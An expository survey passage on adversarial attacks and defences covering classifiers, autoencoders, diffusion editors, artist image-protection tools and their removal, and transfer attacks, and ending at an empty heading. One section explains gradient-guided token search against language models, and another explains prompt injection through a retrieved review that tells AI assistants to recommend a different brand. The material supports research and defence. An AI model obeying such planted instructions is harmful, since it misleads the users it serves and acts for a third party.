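How useful non-robust features are depends on how a network learns. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on pictures containing only robust or only non-robust features, using ordinary labeled training and three methods that learn without labels. They then fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, robust features retained 79% of the accuracy achievable with the original pictures, while non-robust features retained 31%. Li and colleagues consider non-robust features shortcuts that suit one way of training.

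Crawford and colleagues measured how often attacks exploit bugs in a particular network rather than features of the data. They showed each adversarial example to four more networks with the same design but different random starting parameters. If the four networks barely reacted, the researchers counted the example as exploiting a bug in the original network. With a budget of 3/255, about 40% of successful attacks on an ordinary network exploited bugs by their loosest threshold, but at 8/255 only 0.2% did. The method assumes that anything several networks respond to is a feature of the data, although networks of the same design could also share a flaw.

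### Many features in few dimensions

A network represents features as directions in the space of its internal values. When it has more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Researchers call this superposition. If the internal state is h = Σ aᵢvᵢ, where each vᵢ is a direction of length 1 and aᵢ its strength, the network reads feature j as

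vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ)

The last sum is interference. It stays small for ordinary pictures because they activate few features at once. Suppose, however, that 50 unrelated features each overlap with "whiskers" by 0.1. An attacker who raises each of them by 0.2 adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 to the whiskers reading without adding whiskers to the picture. On this account, the overlaps determine which changes fool the classifier, and removing them should remove the weakness.

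Stevinson and colleagues confirmed both predictions in small networks trained on an artificial task. When each label had its own dimension, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. In networks where labels had to share dimensions, PGD's changes pointed in almost exactly the direction predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 means the same direction).

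The fit was looser in image classifiers. When the ten CIFAR-10 labels were compressed into two dimensions, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of an attack on the other labels was 0.89. With ten dimensions, it fell to 0.16. Strong weight decay, which keeps parameters small, raised the correlation to 0.79 even in a network without a deliberate bottleneck. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't the only possible cause.

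In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) make the bolder case that superposition explains adversarial examples. In networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 dimensions, increasing superposition made the networks more vulnerable, and training against attacks reduced superposition. In a ResNet-18, they could show only the second effect, using an indirect measure of superposition. Nobody has a way to adjust superposition directly in a realistic network, so they can't tell how much of the ResNet-18's vulnerability it causes.

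### Does Bayes' rule protect a classifier?

Software can classify a picture x with a generative model by using Bayes' rule to pick the label y with the largest p(x|y)p(y). To choose between "cat" and "dog" with a diffusion model, it adds noise to the picture and has the network estimate that noise once with each label. It repeats this many times and picks the label with the smaller average error, because a smaller error corresponds to a higher estimate of p(x|y).

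There is some reason to expect a classifier built from a generative model to be safer. The generative model has to account for the whole picture, while an ordinary classifier can use any feature that separates the labels. A picture that is improbable under every label could also be flagged as a possible attack.

Because Bayes' rule is an identity, a perfect model of p(x|y) would give exactly the same answers as a perfect model of p(y|x). Any added protection from modelling p(x|y) must therefore come from the two models making different mistakes. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that non-robust features are real patterns in photographs, an accurate generator will learn them too.

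Evidence from related designs is mixed. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) reports good robustness for a classifier built on a diffusion model's internal features, without adversarial training during fine-tuning. Li and colleagues trained diffusion models and other models on images reduced to robust features, and found that classifiers built on these models were largely not robust. Both designs still model p(y|x) in the final step, so neither tests classification by Bayes' rule. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) lists several diffusion classifiers that apply the rule, but notes that the competitive entries on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, rely on adversarial training.

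### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training process. Instead of the average loss, it minimises the average *worst-case* loss over the parameters θ:

min over θ: E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

For each batch of pictures, the software first runs an attack such as PGD against the current network, which approximates the inner maximum. It then adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss on the altered pictures, which keep their correct labels. With seven PGD steps, each update requires seven extra gradient computations, so training takes several times as long.

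In Crawford and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training raised robust accuracy but lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 94.1% to 87.8%. On the feature account, this happens because the classifier has to give up patterns that help when nobody is attacking. The protection also weakens quickly beyond the budget used in training. At 16/255, the adversarially trained network classified only 14.2% of pictures correctly. These attacks aimed for a particular wrong label, which is harder than producing any error, so the figures probably overstate the network's robustness.

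Crawford and colleagues also tried a shortcut proposed by Ilyas and colleagues, which uses an adversarially trained network to filter non-robust features out of the pictures and then trains normally on the result. Robust accuracy was 42.2% at 3/255, but only 2.0% at 8/255.

### Purification by a generator

Purification leaves the classifier alone and cleans its input. A diffusion model first mixes the picture with random noise n,

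x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · n

where a is between 0 and 1, and then removes the noise step by step before the classifier sees the result. The noise is meant to drown the attacker's changes, and the reverse process to restore a natural picture. If a is too close to 1, the attack survives. If it is too small, the cat may disappear too.

With a diffusion purifier, the owner doesn't have to retrain the classifier or know which attack to expect. However, purifying each picture takes a long time, and the classifier loses some accuracy. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) found that diffusion purifiers make classifiers less accurate on pictures that differ slightly from the training data, especially in colour.

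Early tests also overstated the protection. An attacker who knows about the purifier can compute gradients through the whole chain of denoising steps. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites one evaluation that found the gains were overestimated, and another in which robust accuracy fell to 16.8% when the testers held the random noise fixed. A real attacker usually can't predict the noise, so the 16.8% figure is a pessimistic estimate of security in practice. But the drop suggests that much of the apparent protection came from the noise being unpredictable, and relatively little from removing the attack.

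### Randomized smoothing

Adversarial training and purification offer no guarantee, because a better attack may always turn up. Randomized smoothing provides one. The software adds random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Let pA be the probability of that label and pB the probability of the runner-up. No change with an L2 norm below

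R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, it gives 1.28 and −1.28, so

R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64

The formula follows from how far an attacker can shift the votes. Moving the picture a distance r moves all its noisy copies by r, which is r/σ standard deviations of the noise. At worst, the leading label's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ) and the runner-up's rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). The two shares are equal when r = R, which in the example happens at 0.64, where both are 50%.

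The proof makes no assumptions about the network, and a stronger attack cannot defeat the guarantee. But 0.64 is a short distance. Shifting every value in a 224 by 224 pixel photograph by one brightness step gives an L2 norm of 1.52. More noise gives a larger radius for the same probabilities, but makes the pictures harder to classify, which lowers pA. In practice the software estimates the probabilities from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a stated level of confidence, and each picture may need thousands of runs of the network.

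### Why many defences failed

PGD follows gradients, so a defence that makes the gradients useless can stop PGD without removing the adversarial examples. This is called gradient masking. For example, if a defence rounds every pixel value to one of eight levels, a slight change in a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same. The gradient is then zero and PGD has no direction to follow, but the pictures that fool the classifier still exist.

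An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing gradients but apply it when checking the result. Researchers call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If the defence is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. Attacks that use only scores or labels need no gradients. Attacks designed for a particular defence are called adaptive, and many published defences looked strong only because their designers never tried one. Others were tested against an adaptive attack but later failed against a better one.

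Two checks catch some of these mistakes. First, an attack with full access to the gradients should do at least as well as one without them. Second, if the budget is large enough to turn any picture into any other, the attack should always succeed. When either check fails, the attack is faulty, and the robust accuracy measured with it is too high.

### Robust accuracy on RobustBench

RobustBench is a benchmark designed to separate real progress from overestimates of robustness in a literature of more than 3,000 papers. It tests entries with AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks, and lowers an entry's score if someone finds a more effective attack. Even the lowered score is an upper bound on the entry's true robustness, since nobody can try every permitted change to the input.

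The table lists the leading entries under an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The CIFAR-10 results date from April 2026. CIFAR-100 uses images of the same size but has 100 labels. MeanSparse is a component added to a network after training.

| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Under best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, leading entry | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
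| CIFAR-100, leading entry | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100, same network with MeanSparse | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse seemed to raise accuracy under AutoAttack by about two points on both datasets. An attack that used BPDA erased the gain and left each network slightly worse than it was without MeanSparse.

Defences on CIFAR-10 have improved, but slowly. A 2019 model listed by RobustBench scored 59.53%, about 14 points below the current leader, which dates from 2024. Defences now reduce accuracy on clean pictures only slightly. For comparison, the ordinary network that Salvatore and colleagues tested classified 94.78% of clean pictures correctly, but none under attack. The leader needed 300 million generated pictures for its training, so the best-scoring defence depends on a generative model.

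More data and computing power may not close the remaining gap. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which introduced the leading network, projects that robust accuracy will level off below 100% however far developers scale up. In the same study, people also misclassified many of the altered pictures that the network got wrong. At 8/255, some changes damage a picture this small so badly that its original label is no longer a fair test.

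## Attacks on the inputs of generative models

Success is harder to measure for attacks on generators than for attacks on classifiers, because a classifier's answer is either right or wrong, while a rebuilt or edited photograph has no single right version. An attacker may want any output that differs from the proper one, a particular output, or an output too damaged to use. Researchers judge success by training a classifier to label the output, by calculating its distance from a target, or by asking people which of two pictures looks better. Success rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

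### Matching another picture's code

*Adversarial examples for generative models* (Kos, Fischer and Song, 2017) describes two people who share an autoencoder to save bandwidth. The sender encodes a picture and transmits only the code, which the receiver decodes. An attacker with a copy of the autoencoder publishes a slightly altered picture of a kitten. When the sender encodes and transmits it, the receiver's decoder produces a different picture, such as a request to pay money into the attacker's account.

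The attack is possible because the decoder receives nothing except the code. Let E be the encoder, D the decoder, x the kitten and xₜ the picture the attacker wants the receiver to see. If the attacker finds a change δ for which E(x + δ) = E(xₜ), the output is D(E(xₜ)), the ordinary reconstruction of the target. An exact match may need a large change, so the attacker looks for a compromise:

minimise ‖E(x + δ) − E(xₜ)‖² + C‖δ‖² subject to 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1

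A larger C gives a smaller change but a poorer match. Researchers call this method a latent-space attack because "latent representation" is the usual term for the code. Published versions measure the two distances in different ways. The encoder of a variational autoencoder outputs a distribution of codes, so some attacks compare whole distributions and others compare only their averages.

A straight-line approximation shows which encoders are easy to attack. Suppose that moving the picture a distance d in some direction moves the code by σd, and that the code has to move by g to match the target's. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, the attacker minimises (σd − g)² + Cd², which gives

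d = σg / (σ² + C)

and closes a share σ²/(σ² + C) of the gap. With C = 1, a direction with σ = 3 closes 90% of the gap, while one with σ = 0.1 closes only 1%. The attack therefore relies on directions in which the encoder is very sensitive. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion: autoencoders are more robust when the encoder's slopes are small and the codes it outputs are more spread out. The decoder matters too. *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (2019) argues that an attack needs small changes in the picture to cause large changes in the code, and small changes in the code to cause large changes in the output. Adding noise during training makes both steps smoother.

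Kos and colleagues attacked a VAE-GAN, a variational autoencoder trained with a GAN's discriminator to help evaluate its output. They altered photographs of house numbers to try to make the model reconstruct other digits as zeros. About 85 of 100 reconstructions were convincing zeros. The average L2 change to the inputs was 2.80, or about 13 brightness steps per value. In a sample of 12 altered inputs, two already looked like zeros before reconstruction, so the count somewhat overstates the attack's success.

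An attack that compared decoded pictures instead of codes produced only about 5 convincing zeros in 100. It also took nearly four times as long, because the decoder had to run at every step. On faces, however, it worked slightly better than the latent-space attack. Kos and colleagues also trained a classifier on the codes of handwritten digits and attacked it. The classifier gave the attackers' chosen label every time, but many of the reconstructions didn't show that digit.

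Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, measured resistance without setting a threshold for a successful attack. They ran each attack with 51 values of C and combined the size of the change and the closeness to the target into a resistance score, where 100 means that the attack achieved nothing. A simple variational autoencoder scored 25 against latent-space attacks and 27 against attacks on the output. DRAW, which builds a picture over 16 steps and concentrates on one area at a time, scored 95 and 47, so testing it with only the latent-space attack would have made it seem almost immune.

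Weak attacks can also make other autoencoders look safer than they are. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, found that some layers shrink the gradient almost to zero on its way back to the pixels, as in the gradient masking that misled testers of classifiers. Their remedy is to maximise a product:

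(change in the output) × (sum of the changes after each layer)

By the product rule, the attack's gradient includes the slope of each intermediate layer's change, multiplied by the change in the output. These terms can still guide the attack when the slope of the output vanishes. On NVAE, an autoencoder with many such layers, the attack distorted the output 38% to 57% more than the strongest earlier attacks. Against a defence that corrects suspicious codes, the gain reached 102%. The attack had little or no advantage on undefended autoencoders without such layers.

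### Is the encoder or the denoiser weaker?

Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, is a latent diffusion model. It runs the diffusion process on an autoencoder's codes, which takes less computing power than working on pixels. To edit a photograph, the software encodes it, adds noise to the code, removes the noise under the guidance of a written instruction, and decodes the result. An attacker who alters the photograph can aim at either of two parts:

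- Encoder: minimise ‖E(x + δ) − E(y)‖², so that the code resembles that of another picture y.
- Denoiser: maximise the average of ‖n̂(zₜ, t) − n‖², where zₜ is the altered picture's code after t steps of noise, n is the noise and n̂ is the network's estimate of it. This is the loss that training lowers.

Both attacks usually run PGD within an L-infinity budget. Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation*, concluded that the encoder is the weak part, even when the attack aims at the denoiser. With pixels and codes on a common scale, the change in the code could be ten times as large as the change in the picture. The spoiled edits also resembled what the decoder produced from the altered code without any denoising. When the team altered the codes directly, the denoiser still estimated the noise reasonably well,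 even with a budget nearly ten times as large as the one for pixels.

The added noise is a likely explanation. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, a change of 16/255 of the full range is about 0.125. Halfway through the process, when picture and noise have equal weight, the change has shrunk to 0.09, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.71. If an encoder first made the change ten times as large, it would be 0.89 at that point, and the noise would no longer easily mask it.

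Diffusion models that work directly on pixels have no encoder, so they can be used to test whether attacks depend on one. In *Pixel is a Barrier*, Xue and Chen (2024) attacked models with and without an encoder, using a budget of 16/255. They measured the damage by FID, a distance between two collections of images that is larger when they look less alike. FID rose from 45 to 226 for edits by Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has an encoder, but changed by no more than 2 for three pixel-based models.

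An earlier experiment suggests the opposite. *On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) attacked different parts of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a budget of 0.1, then measured how similar edits of the altered pictures were to edits of the clean ones, with 1 meaning identical. Attacking the encoder lowered the similarity to 0.226, which was no better than adding random noise, which lowered it to 0.198. Attacking one type of layer in the denoiser lowered it to 0.076.

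The two findings are compatible. These attackers changed pixels, so even an attack on the denoiser had to pass through the encoder, which may have amplified it. The encoder attack in this experiment also ran for only 15 steps and pushed the code away from the original in any direction, instead of towards a chosen picture. Overall, the evidence suggests that the encoder makes latent diffusion models vulnerable, but the most damaging change isn't always the one that moves the code furthest.

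### Altering pictures to protect them

Artists and photographers use the same attacks to protect their work. Before publishing a picture, the owner alters it slightly in a way meant to make a generator fail when somebody else edits the picture or imitates its style. Technically, the owner is then the attacker, and the person misusing the picture tries to make the model robust.

PhotoGuard is designed to prevent editing. The version that needs less computation changes a photograph so that its encoding resembles that of a plain grey image. Glaze is designed to stop people from imitating an artist by fine-tuning a generator (continuing its training) on a few of the artist's works. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), Glaze picks another style that is neither too close to the artist's own nor too far from it. It then moves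 the picture's features towards those of a version in that style while keeping the visible difference below a limit. Mist can attack the encoder and the denoiser together, and Anti-DreamBooth raises the denoiser's error.

#### Tests of style protection

In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth on ten artists, five historical and five contemporary. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures by each artist, and tried to get around the protection by cleaning the pictures with ordinary image-processing tools or changing how the model generated images. Five paid annotators then compared each result with an imitation made from unprotected pictures. The success rate is how often they preferred the imitation made from protected pictures. A rate of 50% means they had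 no preference, so the protection had no effect, and a rate near 0% means it worked.

The best single cleaning method had a median success rate above 40% against each tool. Even without cleaning, annotators preferred 30% of the imitations made from Glaze-protected pictures. Glaze's original evaluation implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues attribute the difference to small changes in the imitator's fine-tuning software, which the artist cannot control.

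When annotators could pick the best of four methods for each image, imitations of protected art did at least as well as imitations of unprotected art for most artists. That comparison favours the imitator, who got four attempts per image instead of one. The annotators were also not professional artists, though Hönig and colleagues note that ordinary buyers aren't either. Protection varied widely between artists. It seemed strongest for those whose style the model couldn't imitate well from unprotected pictures, but artists can't check whether they are in that group.

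Glaze's developers had rejected an earlier removal method because its evaluation relied on automated scores and it worked poorly for contemporary artists. Hönig and colleagues therefore used human judges, and found almost the same success rate for contemporary artists (43.5%) as for historical ones (42.2%). They told the tools' developers about their results before publication, and Glaze's developers released version 2.1 to resist the methods in the study. Hönig and colleagues replied that the update does not protect pictures already online. An artist has to choose a protection first, so an imitator can save the picture and wait for a better way to remove the protection.

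A year later, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, exploited the regularity of the changes. According to the University of Cambridge (2025), their software can recognise a protected picture, work out what the protection added and remove it. It learns the pattern from publicly available examples. The university reports that in tests the software detected 99.98% of pictures altered with Nightshade, a related tool that corrupts a generator's training. That figure doesn't measure how useful the restored pictures were for training, and it doesn't cover Glaze. But Glaze's changes also contain patterns that recur from picture to picture, so the same approach could apply to them. The team gives its code only to researchers who request it.

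The robustness of pixel-based diffusion models creates another problem for artists, because these models can remove the protection from their pictures. Xue and Chen used one to clean pictures protected by AdvDM, which attacks the denoiser. Protection had raised the FID of later edits from 166 to 297, and cleaning brought it back to 161. Cleaning with a latent diffusion model left it at 300, presumably because that model has the same kind of vulnerable encoder.

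Some newer protections are designed with removal in mind. *BlurGuard* (2025) measures a protection by its worst result across seven cleaning methods, and reports doing better than earlier protections on nearly all measures, including on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1. Testing cleaned files is fairer than testing untouched ones, but a later imitator could use other cleaning methods. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) warns that general-purpose image models can already remove protections and will probably get better at it.

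#### Protection against newer editors

A protection can also fail because the generator has changed. Changes built for diffusion models, for example, often have no effect on GANs, as Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture-Agnostic Feature Synergy for Universal Defense Against Heterogeneous Generative Threats*, found. Even among diffusion models, newer editors use the original photograph differently. A network called a transformer processes its code alongside the written instruction and the unfinished new picture. For each part of the new picture, the network divides a total weight of 1, called attention, among these three sources:

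a(instruction) + a(new picture) + a(original) = 1

DeContext, a protection designed for these editors, lowers the weight on the original. If the weights are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the last, which belongs to the original, falls to zero, the other two grow to about 0.43 and 0.57. The editor can still follow the instruction, but the picture may show a different person. *Copying As Defense* (Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces CaD, which pushes the weight on the original towards 1 in the network's early layers. This leaves almost no weight for the instruction, so the editor tends to copy the photograph instead of changing it.

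They compared the methods on two editors with a budget of 12/255, using 20 portraits and 30 full-body pictures with 15 edits each. Another AI model judged whether each edit followed the instruction, kept the person recognisable and avoided obvious flaws. The table shows the share of edits that succeeded, so lower figures mean better protection.

| Editor and pictures | Unprotected | PhotoGuard | DeContext | CaD |
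|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX Kontext, portraits | 82.0% | 78.0% | 21.0% | 16.0% |
| FLUX Kontext, full-body | 81.6% | 81.8% | 24.9% | 5.1% |
| FIBO Edit, portraits | 80.0% | 82.3% | 59.7% | 18.3% |
| FIBO Edit, full-body | 81.8% | 81.3% | 66.4% | 56.4% |

PhotoGuard's encoder attack made almost no difference. CaD did best of these methods in every row, but more than half the edits still succeeded in the last row, compared with 47.6% under a different attack on the denoiser. An edit counts as a failure if the person is no longer recognisable, so DeContext also gets credit for fake pictures that show somebody else.

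Abdel Magid and colleagues attribute their results to increasing attention instead of reducing it. When they reduced it in the same early layers, edit success fell only from 81.6% to 80.7%. DeContext, which reduces attention in later layers, lowered edit success to 24.9% on the same pictures, so the choice of layers matters as well as whether attention is increased or reduced. CaD needs full access to the editor and 11 to 13 minutes of computation per picture, and its designers didn't test whether it survives compression or deliberate cleaning.

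Someone who runs an open generator on their own computer can get around a picture's protection by changing the generator instead of cleaning the picture. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) describes a method that adapts the autoencoder until protective changes no longer work. A developer might also weaken the protection unintentionally. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) reports that adversarial training of the autoencoder improves both robustness and image quality, which gives developers a reason to remove the weakness that artists rely on. Some researchers now build protection into the generator, for instance by training its autoencoder to turn marked pictures into a fixed pattern. This protection helps only if people use the protected version and don't retrain it.

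### Searching for a text input

Some language models also accept pictures, which an attacker can alter using the model's gradients. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues used this method to make two openly available models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, describe pictures wrongly. In one example, the attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.0006, less than a sixth of a brightness step. Saving the picture as an ordinary image file would probably erase such a small change, so the result is better evidence of the model's sensitivity than of a practical attack.

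With text, an attacker could adjust the token embeddings by gradient descent, as with pixels. But the result would usually lie between the embeddings of real tokens, and rounding it to the nearest token could undo the attack. An attacker who can only type text has to search among whole tokens.

Suppose the attacker wants a model to produce a particular output y₁, …, yₘ and may add k tokens, a₁ to aₖ, to an input x. The task is

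maximise Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | x, a₁, …, aₖ, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and k = 20, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible additions, and two million ways to replace a single token in any one of them. An attacker with white-box access can rank all two million replacements from one gradient, using the same word-swap estimate as for text classifiers. The attacker then runs the model on a few hundred of the top-ranked replacements, keeps the best and repeats. Testing 500 candidates per round takes 4,000 times fewer runs than testing them all, although the search can still get stuck.

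An attack on a film-review classifier has to preserve the review's meaning, but text added to a prompt may not need to mean anything if nobody reads it, so the attacker has more freedom in choosing it. However, searching for such text can produce strange strings that a filter could catch, unless the attacker restricts the search to natural-looking sentences.

### Instructions hidden in data

Prompt injection often needs no search at all, because the attacker can write the instruction in plain language. An assistant that answers questions from web pages typically joins its owner's instructions s, the user's request u and the retrieved text d into one sequence of tokens. The model then computes

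p(y | s, u, d)

This formula does not separate instructions from data. Suppose a user asks for a summary of reviews of a cat carrier, and one review contains a sentence telling AI assistants to recommend a different brand. The model has been trained to follow instructions in its input, which includes that sentence. The user typed nothing unusual and may never see the review.

Databases had a similar problem when programs pasted users' text into commands. Programmers largely solved it by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equally strict separation. Developers can put markers around retrieved text and train the model to ignore instructions between them, but the markers are part of the same input. This training makes the model less likely to follow the hidden instruction, but it still can.

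For an attack through retrieved text to do harm, the system must retrieve the text, the model must follow it, and the surrounding software must allow the resulting action. The overall probability is

P(retrieved) × P(followed, if retrieved) × P(allowed, if followed)

If these probabilities are 10%, 20% and 50%, the attack works 1% of the time. Over 100 independent requests, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A low success rate per attempt therefore offers little protection when an assistant reads thousands of pages. The owner can reduce the last probability without making the model more robust, for example by preventing an assistant that reads reviews from sending email or making purchases.

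## When an attack made on one model works on another

An attacker who cannot see a model's parameters may still be able to attack it without querying it first. They alter a photograph to fool a surrogate, a model they control, and then submit it to the victim, the model they are attacking. Transferability is how often this works. The victim's owner has no warning, because the first photograph the attacker submits may succeed.

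### How much of the attack survives

Let g be the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to the pixels, and ĝ the same gradient for the surrogate. Within an L2 budget ε, the best single step against the surrogate goes the full distance along its own gradient:

δ = ε · ĝ / ‖ĝ‖

If the victim's loss is close to a straight line over that distance, it rises by

δ · g = ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with white-box access to the victim would step along g itself and raise the loss by ε · ‖g‖. The cosine is therefore the share of the white-box effect that survives. At a cosine of 0.3 the attack keeps 30% of its effect, and at zero it achieves nothing. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived this result and used it to explain why some surrogates work better than others.

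A cosine of 0.3 may sound low, but two random directions in the space of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph typically have a cosine of about 0.003. For an L-infinity budget, the share that survives is

Σ sign(ĝᵢ) · gᵢ / Σ |gᵢ|

which measures how often the two models agree on whether to brighten or darken a value, with steep slopes counting for more. If all the slopes are equally steep, agreement on 65% of the values gives 0.3.

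An attack that keeps 30% of its effect won't necessarily fool the victim on 30% of photographs, because the label changes only if the score falls far enough. In the earlier linear example, a budget of 8/255 lowered a score of 3 by 4.7 and changed the label from "cat" to "dog". With 30% of the effect, the score falls by only 1.4, and the victim still gives "cat" a probability of 0.83. To change the label, the attacker would need a budget of about 17/255 instead of just over 5/255. In general, the attack works if ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ is larger than the rise in loss needed to change the label. Transfer is therefore more likely with a large budget, a victim with steep gradients, a well-aligned surrogate and a photograph that the victim already classifies with low confidence.

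### Choosing a surrogate

Szegedy et al. and Goodfellow et al. noticed in their first experiments with adversarial examples that an example made for one model can also fool another. In 2016, Papernot et al. attacked unseen models by using surrogates, which are models that stand in for the target. Liu, Chen et al. attacked several surrogates at once that same year. Tramèr et al. observed in 2017 that adversarial examples transfer better where the decision boundaries of different models intersect. Separately trained models have similar gradients partly because they learn the same non-robust features from similar data.

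Demontis and colleagues tested their formula on classifiers that distinguish handwritten eights from nines. They trained each victim on 5,900 digits and each surrogate on 5,900 different ones, and never queried the victim. Attacks kept more of their white-box effect when the gradients of the surrogate and victim were better aligned. Attacks made on simple surrogates, whose training penalised large parameters, transferred better on average than those made on complex ones, even with only a fifth of the training data. The loss of a complex model has many small bumps, which move when the model learns from a different sample. An attack can climb one and end at a picture that fools only the surrogate.

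Whether an attack transfers also depends on the design of the model it is used against. Random forests, in which many decision trees vote on the label, were easy to fool on images of digits. One tree labeled an image "eight" if a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Random forests were much harder to fool in a test on Android malware, where the attacker could add at most 30 of 5,000 possible features to a program and so affected few of the trees.

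Researchers also widely accept that pictures transfer better when the surrogate misclassifies them with high confidence. A Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0 stops as soon as the surrogate's output changes, which may not be far enough to fool the victim, because the victim's boundary probably lies somewhere slightly different.

### More than 100 attacks under the same conditions

Wang and colleagues compared more than 100 transfer attacks on 1,000 photographs, with an L-infinity budget of 16/255. They usually used a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The victim models included three other convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defended models. Vision transformers divide a picture into patches and relate them through attention. Attacks designed to cause any wrong label usually ran for ten steps.

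I-FGSM succeeded 99.6% of the time on the surrogate, ResNet-50, but only 36.5% on VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and 7.5% on ViT, a standard vision transformer. FGSM succeeded more often on both of these models, at 54.6% and 11.9%, although its single step is a much weaker attack on the surrogate. I-FGSM's extra steps tailor the image to details of the surrogate that the other two models don't share.

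Wang and colleagues sort the remedies into six families:

- Gradient-based attacks change how the attacker uses the gradient. MI-FGSM keeps a running total, gₖ₊₁ = μgₖ + ∇L/‖∇L‖₁, and follows its sign. A slope that appears in only one step soon fades, while one that recurs builds up.
- Input transformations compute the gradient on changed copies of the picture. DIM resizes the picture at random and pads it back to a fixed size, so the attack cannot depend on exact pixel positions.
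- Advanced objectives replace the usual loss. FIA hides random parts of the picture to find which internal features consistently matter to the label, and then weakens those features.
- Generation-based attacks train a network to produce the changes. LTP's network learns to move a classifier's internal features as far as possible from their original values.
- Model-related attacks alter the surrogate or the way gradients pass through it. In a ResNet, each block adds its output to a shortcut copy of its input, and SGM gives more weight to the gradient that returns through the shortcut.
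- Ensemble attacks use several surrogates. The basic version averages the predictions of four convolutional networks, including VGG-16.

The table gives the success rates of these examples and the best result in each family against ViT, leaving out attacks built on ViT itself.

| Family | Example | VGG-16 | ViT | Best on ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | MI-FGSM | 57.9% | 14.5% | 68.4% (MEF) |
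| Input transformation | DIM | 71.0% | 27.5% | 90.6% (OPS) |
| Advanced objective | FIA | 71.2% | 12.6% | 52.7% (BFA) |
| Generation-based | LTP | 99.8% | 53.5% | 56.3% (DSVA) |
| Model-related | SGM | 73.2% | 18.9% | 75.3% (DRA) |
| Ensemble | Four networks | A surrogate | 32.2% | 53.7% (MBA) |

The best methods remove much of the gap between an attack's success rate on the surrogate and on the victim. OPS, which combines transformations of the picture with random changes, had a success rate of at least 90% on all seven undefended victims. MEF looks for pictures whose neighbours also have a high loss, because a broad region of high loss is more likely than a narrow one to exist in another model.

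Strong attacks often need gradients for many copies of a picture at every step, and Wang and colleagues ask researchers to report this extra computation. They also found that some newer attacks were worse than older ones. VMI-FGSM, which averages gradients from slightly altered versions of the picture, succeeded against ViT on 31.9% of photographs, while the later AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM succeeded on 13.2% and 15.1%. Researchers had often compared new attacks with weak ones, or with attacks from another family.

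### Why several surrogates help

The cosine formula shows what an attacker gains from an ensemble. Suppose that K surrogates each have a cosine of c with the victim and r with one another. If the attacker scales their gradients to equal length and adds them, the sum has a cosine with the victim of

c · √(K / (1 + (K − 1)r))

With c = r = 0.3, using four surrogates raises the cosine from 0.30 to about 0.44, because the parts they share with the victim add up while their individual differences partly cancel. If the surrogates closely resemble one another, with r = 0.9, the cosine rises only to 0.31. No number of surrogates can raise it above c/√r, which is about 0.55 when c = r = 0.3.

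In the benchmark, MI-FGSM's success rate on ViT rose from 14.5% with one surrogate to 32.2% with four different ones. Ghost Networks, which makes many variants of one network by randomly disabling parts of it, reached only 18.2%.

### Ordinary errors counted as successes

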